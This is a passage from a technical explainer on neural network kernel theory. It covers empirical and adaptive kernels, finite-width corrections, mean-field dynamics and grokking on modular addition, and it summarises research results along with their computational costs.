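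Two studies give different but compatible accounts of when the kernel improves. Stanislav Fort and colleagues reported in 2020 that it changes rapidly for a few epochs and slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel at many points during training on 64,000 images. For the first half epoch it barely improved, and the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of a slower phase until the network had nearly fitted its training data. This is compatible with the earlier result because steady progress on a logarithmic scale means less and less progress per epoch.

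The final kernel describes a trained network but doesn't predict how training will turn out. Its entries depend on the labels, whereas the formulas for average test error assume a kernel chosen independently of them. The final kernel also changes as the dataset grows. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images and fitted each kernel to 500 images. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had learning curves with exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. These curves are flat partly because the kernels already contain information from thousands of labels, so their error starts lower. But no fixed kernel reproduced the network's exponent of 0.307.

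### Uses of the empirical kernel

The final kernel can be used to find out what features a network has learned. If regression with this kernel approximates the network, and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, then the corresponding eigenvectors should contain most of what the network computes. Lin tested this on a toy model of superposition, in which a network has to store more features than it has neurons. The network had to reconstruct 50 features from a hidden layer of 10 or 40 units, and some features counted more in the loss than others.

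The eigenvalues of the final kernel dropped sharply at two places. The first drop marked the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the second came after 50 eigenvalues, the total number of features. After Lin rescaled the kernel to make the less important features more visible, the leading eigenvectors matched the individual features almost one to one. A similar analysis recovered the known features of a network trained on modular addition.

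This was a fairly easy test. Each output of the toy network corresponds to one feature, so a kernel with a separate block for each pair of outputs is already partly organised by feature. Lin also knew the right answers in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

A second use is to explain individual predictions. The output of kernel regression is a sum, Σ α_i K(x_i, x), with one term for each training example. In 2023, Andrew Engel and colleagues used this to approximate trained classifiers with kernel models and trace their decisions back to training examples. Because the full empirical NTK is large, they replaced the block of values for each pair of inputs with the sum of its diagonal, and compressed the gradients by random projection. The kernel models followed the networks' outputs well enough for the researchers to call them effective surrogates. The explanations are reliable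 only to the extent that the kernel model matches the network, which one has to check in each case.

The third use is fine-tuning language models, whose weights have already been trained on a large body of text. Researchers can compute the kernel before fine-tuning begins, so they can use it to make real predictions. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues asked why a model with over 100 million weights doesn't overfit a few dozen examples. They extended the theory to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's original training. With a good prompt, the model has little left to learn, so its weights need to change only slightly.

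Later work has used this picture to study LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a low-rank change to each weight matrix. In 2024, Uijeong Jang, Jason Lee and Ernest Ryu proved that in the kernel regime, with n training examples, a rank of order √n is enough to keep gradient descent from getting stuck in poor solutions.

Fine-tuning doesn't always stay in the kernel regime, though. In 2023, Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, Alessandro Favero and Pascal Frossard fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and then replaced the network with its linear approximation around the weights it had before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped, so the weights had changed too much for the approximation to hold.

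## Can the kernel be allowed to change during training, and at what price?

The kernel can change during training. In an infinitely wide network it freezes because of the factor that multiplies the output, and a different factor lets it adapt to the labels at any width. However, the adapted kernel is not known in advance, because it depends on the regression weights, which in turn depend on the kernel. Solving for both together usually means inverting a dataset-sized matrix many times, which can take more computation than training the network.

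### How the output scale selects the limit

Take the network with one hidden layer of N units and divide its output by an extra factor γ:

f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) Σ a_j g(w_j · x)

Multiplying the learning rate by γ² makes the initial speed of learning independent of γ. Each weight then moves at a rate of order γ² · 1/(γ√N) = γ/√N. Setting γ = 1 gives the standard scaling, where the movement vanishes as N grows. If instead γ = γ_0√N with γ_0 fixed, each weight moves by order γ_0 at any width. For 10,000 units and γ_0 = 1, weights move by about 100% of their size, compared with 1% when γ = 1.

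This second choice is mean-field scaling. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, show that in this set-up no other dependence on N allows feature learning at infinite width. Setting γ_0 = 0 recovers the fixed NTK. At γ_0 = 1 their equations match those Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived for maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer of a deep network learn features at infinite width. The random initial function also disappears, because its size is of order 1/γ.

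### Corrections in powers of 1/width

The smallest change to the fixed-kernel theory keeps the standard scaling and adds corrections for finite width N, starting with a term of order 1/N, then one of order 1/N², and so on. The 1/N term already includes a little feature learning. Part of this term is cubic in the fixed kernel's error, whereas kernel regression is linear in the labels.

This correction is larger than its factor 1/N suggests. Ringel and colleagues find that the cubic term also contains a factor n². If the squared error of the fixed kernel falls like n^−a, the term scales as n^(2−3a/2)/N, so it shrinks with more data only if a is above 4/3. The measured values of a that they cite run from 0.26 to about 1. At a = 0.5, ten times as much data makes the correction about 18 times larger. The later terms are also large when the fixed kernel's error is large, so the series is useful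 when that error is already small. In *Mean field sequence* (2026), an introduction for researchers who study the internals of networks, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan likewise say that corrections work only where the Gaussian process does well by itself.

Even the first correction takes a lot of algebra to derive. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) replaced most of this algebra with a method from particle physics. One draws a point for each quantity in the average, connects the points in every way the rules permit, and translates each drawing into a formula. The rules also give each drawing's power of 1/N, which makes it easy to see which drawings to keep. The results are recursions from layer to layer, like those for the infinite-width kernels.

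In their tests on fully connected networks before training, the corrected kernels matched averages over random networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also proved that for the ReLU, the average of Θ(x, x) needs no correction at any width, although the average for two different inputs does. The diagrams also give recursions for the further quantities needed to predict how the kernel changes during training. Many of these depend on four inputs, so a full table of one such quantity for 1,000 training examples would have 10¹² entries.

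The first correction is still useful in practice. Engineers often tune learning rates and weight decay on a small network and then rescale them for a large one. Rescaling them so that the first correction stays the same works well in practice, even for datasets far too large for the series to converge. Ringel and colleagues say there is no theoretical explanation for this yet.

### Multiplying the kernel by one number

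A stronger correction allows the kernel to change by a large amount but restricts the form of the change. Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2021 that in deep linear networks, finite width has the same effect on the average prediction as multiplying the kernel by a number. Pacelli and coauthors extended the result to nonlinear networks in 2023. In the version that Ringel and colleagues derive, the kernel becomes K/(1 + C/N), where C solves a scalar equation with C on both sides. The kernel grows if the labels are much larger than expected under the prior and shrinks if they are much smaller.

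Solving one more scalar equation takes almost no computation, but the change accomplishes little. Doubling the kernel has the same effect on the prediction as halving the ridge. In the two-point example from the first section, with labels (1, −1) and a ridge of 0.5, doubling the kernel raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.67. Without a ridge, the factor of 2 cancels and the prediction stays at 1.0.

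The factor also multiplies every eigenvalue equally, so a kernel that treats all input directions alike continues to do so and still needs on the order of d^k examples to learn a target of degree k. The derivation assumes that a certain sum over the data is Gaussian. Ringel and colleagues show that this assumption fails once the network has learned the linear part of the target and mainly the higher-degree parts remain, which is when real networks gain most from feature learning.

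### A kernel that changes shape

Inbar Seroussi, Gadi Naveh and Zohar Ringel let the whole kernel adapt. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, apply the method to networks with one hidden layer, trained with noise and weight decay until they reach equilibrium. Let v be the prior variance of each hidden weight and s² that of each output weight, rescaled so that it doesn't depend on the width. In the notation used here, the solution satisfies three equations:

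1. α = (K + δI)⁻¹ y
2. p(w) ∝ exp(−|w|²/2v + (γ_0² s²/2) (Σ α_i g(w · x_i))²)
3. K(x, x') = s² E[g(w · x) g(w · x')], with w drawn from p(w)

The first line is ordinary kernel regression, which again requires the inverse of a dataset-sized matrix. The second gives the distribution of a hidden unit's weights. Its first term is the prior, and its second makes weights more probable when the unit's outputs line up with α, which is proportional to the part of the labels that the network hasn't fitted. The third line computes a new kernel from these units, and the three steps repeat. In the standard scaling γ_0² is 1/N, so at infinite width the second term vanishes and the kernel is the NNGP kernel.

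The two-point example shows the loop at work. Suppose the network has no nonlinearity, so that p(w) stays Gaussian. The labels (1, −1) lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, and only that eigenvalue changes. Calling its new value μ, the three lines combine into

1/μ = 1/0.5 − 2γ_0²/(μ + δ)²

For δ = 0.5 and γ_0² = 0.25, repeatedly substituting μ into the right-hand side gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.61, 0.63 and finally 0.62. The fraction of the labels that regression fits rises from 0.50 to 0.55. For γ_0² = 1, a solution at μ = 0.95 raises the fraction to 0.66, but repeated substitution never finds it because the first step gives 1/μ = 0. A solver therefore has to take smaller steps.

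Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the idea behind the loop on a trained network with 2,048 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs. They trained 2,048 new units one at a time, each against only the finished network. Together, the new units reproduced the clover-shaped distribution of the original weights, and a network built from them had a similar loss. Units trained against a network closer to a Gaussian process did not reproduce that network's weight distribution.

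### What the loop costs

The kernel is new in every round, so a solver can't reuse the previous Cholesky factorisation. For a network with 1,000 hidden units and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, one training pass takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations, and 100 passes take 6 × 10¹³. A single factorisation takes 4 × 10¹³, so 50 rounds of the loop take about 30 times as much computation as the training. With a million images, even one round takes over 250 times as much as 100 passes. These ratios are rough, because the noisy training that the theory describes may need many more passes and conjugate gradients would speed up the loop. But with exact factorisation, the ratio grows as the square of the number of images. Ringel and colleagues warn about theories whose "solutions" consist of equations that are harder to solve than the network is to train.

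Averaging over datasets can again remove the matrix. Ringel and colleagues do this for a linear convolutional network whose input consists of √d patches with √d coordinates each, with a target that applies one filter to every patch. Symmetry reduces the loop to a single number, the variance of the hidden weights along the target filter. The fixed kernel needs on the order of d examples, while the adapted kernel needs d^(3/4) or √d, depending on the scaling. For d = 10,000, these are of order 10,000, 1,000 and 100. The calculation assumes Gaussian inputs and a known target, so it doesn't apply to photographs.

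### Following the kernel through training

The loop above describes only the end of noisy training. Bordelon and Pehlevan's dynamical mean-field theory covers the whole course of gradient descent in deep networks. It solves for two main kernels per layer, one comparing activations and one comparing gradients, for every pair of inputs at every pair of times. Given a guess at these kernels, one can simulate the random path that a typical hidden unit follows during training. Averaging over many simulated units gives new kernels, and the procedure repeats until the kernels stop changing from one round to the next.

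This method takes polynomial time, while Yang and Hu's earlier exact method takes exponential time. Its matrices are still huge, with nT rows for n examples and T time steps, so 1,000 examples and 100 steps give a kernel of 80 GB. But the theory stays accurate at strengths of feature learning where a fixed kernel and first-order corrections both fail. Bordelon and Pehlevan also found that convolutional networks of different widths trained on CIFAR images had similar losses and kernels throughout training when they had the same γ_0.

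Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, used the theory to find out when the end result of feature learning is itself a kernel regression. Weight decay turns out to be the key. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^h, as in a ReLU network without biases, where h is the number of layers of weights. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the output at the rate λh f, and training stops changing the outputs when

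Θ(y − f) = λh f

Solving for f gives Θ(Θ + λhI)⁻¹y, which is kernel regression with the final NTK and a ridge of λh. Without weight decay, traces of the initial weights persist and the argument fails. In a test on two classes of CIFAR-10, the network's predictions matched those of the final kernel only when the network was trained with weight decay. This partly answers the question of when regression with a network's final kernel reproduces the network.

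In classifying airplanes versus automobiles, the adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the fixed ones, except over a narrow range of small training set sizes, where feature learning led to overfitting. Networks with 5,000 hidden units closely followed the theory. For a deeper network trained on 1,000 images, Lauditi and colleagues started their solver from the trained network's own kernels plus some noise. The result shows that the trained network is near a stable solution of the equations, but it isn't a prediction from the data alone. They leave a solver that needs less computation to future work.

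### Modular addition

Adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p is a good test case, because fixed kernels do badly at it and networks often show a delay called grokking. A network first memorises the training examples while failing on all others, and much later it starts to get the others right.

A symmetry argument explains the kernels' failure. Each of the two input numbers is one-hot encoded, and a fully connected network treats all input positions alike, so its kernel is unchanged when the values of the first number and those of the second are relabelled independently. For each possible answer c, the target is a p-by-p table with a 1 wherever a + b has remainder c on division by p. After we subtract the average, every row and column of this table sums to zero. Such tables form a space of dimension (p − 1)². The relabellings preserve no smaller nonzero subspace,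 so the kernel has the same learnability for every table in the space. By the conservation law, that learnability is at most n/(p − 1)².

For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs. The squared error is at least 24% of the error from always guessing the average when half the pairs are used for training, and at least 81% when a tenth are. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that kernel methods with this symmetry need a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large p is.

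Mohamadi and colleagues proved that networks can generalise from fewer pairs. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and a quadratic nonlinearity needs only about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it fits the training data with a large margin relative to its largest weight. In their experiments, the empirical NTK barely changed until the network had fitted its training examples, then changed drastically. So the network first behaves like a kernel method and memorises, and weak regularisation later pushes it towards a solution that generalises. Starting from smaller weights shortened or removed the delay between memorising and generalising.

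Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives such a solution explicitly. The hidden weights are cosine waves. Squaring cos(2πka/p) + cos(2πkb/p) produces a term cos(2πk(a + b)/p), which depends only on a + b. Adding these terms over many frequencies k, with the right phases, gives a peak at the correct answer.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived these waves from the fixed-point loop. The symmetries of the task keep the target an eigenvector of the adapted kernel, so the only unknown is ρ, the fraction of the target that the network has not learned. Let r be the squared strength of one frequency in a hidden unit's weights, assumed equal for the two inputs. The negative log-probability of r is then proportional to

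p [r − uρ²r² + (b/3)r³]

The first term comes from the prior, the second rewards fitting the target, and the third is an extra penalty on large weights. The coefficient u grows as the noise δ falls. At high noise the minimum at r = 0 is the lowest, and units carry no particular frequency. As the noise falls, a second minimum forms well away from zero. It becomes as deep as the first when (uρ²)² = 4b/3, and units start to jump to it. With the paper's parameter values and ρ = 1, this happens at δ ≈ 0.24, close to the value of 0.227 from the full numerical solution.

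Each unit that specialises reduces ρ, which weakens the pull on the others to specialise, so the units don't all change at once. As the number of specialised units grows, uρ² stays near its threshold. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel compare this to vapour condensing, where each new droplet lowers the pressure that makes droplets form. Since u is proportional to 1/δ², ρ falls in proportion to δ. At δ = 0.175, where the mixed phase ends, this rule gives ρ = 0.74, and they report about 0.7.

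Vaintrob and Greenspan say that this explains the network completely, has been verified to extremely high precision, and predicts the fraction of the data at which the switch occurs. The paper's main text supports a weaker claim. Its calculation for modular addition uses all p² pairs and varies the noise, so there are no unseen pairs to test generalisation. The cubic penalty was also chosen for convenience. The networks in the main text were trained on a different task, a cubic function of one direction among 150. The theory matched the distribution of their weights well, and they began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need about 500,000. Huang and Deng note that whether the change from lazy training to feature learning is sharp depends on the model.

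### Giving up exact values

One alternative to solving such loops for exact answers is to estimate only how the required data grows with the size of the problem. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, start from the probability e^−E that a network with random weights happens to match the target. The training data must outweigh this improbability, and each example can contribute an amount of order 1/δ to the log-probability, so learning takes at least on the order of δE examples.

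Estimating E means finding the least improbable way for a random network to match the target. For a cubic target along one direction of a d-dimensional input and a network with hidden layers of N_1 and N_2 units, they compare three patterns:

| Pattern | Order of E |
|---|---|
| No unit learns a feature | d³ |
| A few second-layer units pick out the direction | (N_2 d)^(1/2) |
| A few first-layer units pick out the direction, and every second-layer unit carries a weak copy of the target | (N_1 N_2 d)^(1/3) |

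The second row comes from minimizing the sum of two contributions to E. Making M units pick out the direction adds about Md, because each has to single out one of d equally likely directions. Producing the target from these units adds about N_2/M. The sum is smallest at M = √(N_2/d). With d = 100 and N_2 = 400, M is 2 and E is a few hundred, compared with a million in the first row.

The third pattern has the smallest E when N_1 is below about √(N_2 d), so widening the first layer should move the specialised units from the first layer to the second, and experiments showed this switch. For an attention layer, the same method predicts that the data needed for a certain cubic target grows as the square root of the context length. Learning curves for different context lengths overlapped after rescaling by that prediction.

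The method doesn't require a matrix inverse, but it drops all constant factors, so it can predict that doubling d doubles the data a network needs, but not whether 1,000 examples are enough. The rules for how features pass from layer to layer are heuristics, and the bound becomes uninformative as the ridge goes to zero. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel also leave open how several features interact, as they do in superposition.

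Vaintrob and Greenspan see the main value of mean-field theory in interpretability. Explaining a mechanism inside a network means matching it to an idealised model that people understand, and the theory can supply such models. They argue that it would have produced the cosine waves of modular addition even if nobody had found them by inspecting trained networks. They also say that its mathematics is harder than that of Gaussian processes, and that it works best for shallow networks or shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. Because the regimes exist only at infinite width, they think one can sensibly ask which limit a particular behaviour resembles, but not which regime a real network is in. They place handwritten digits nearer the Gaussian process limit and modular addition nearer the mean-field limit.
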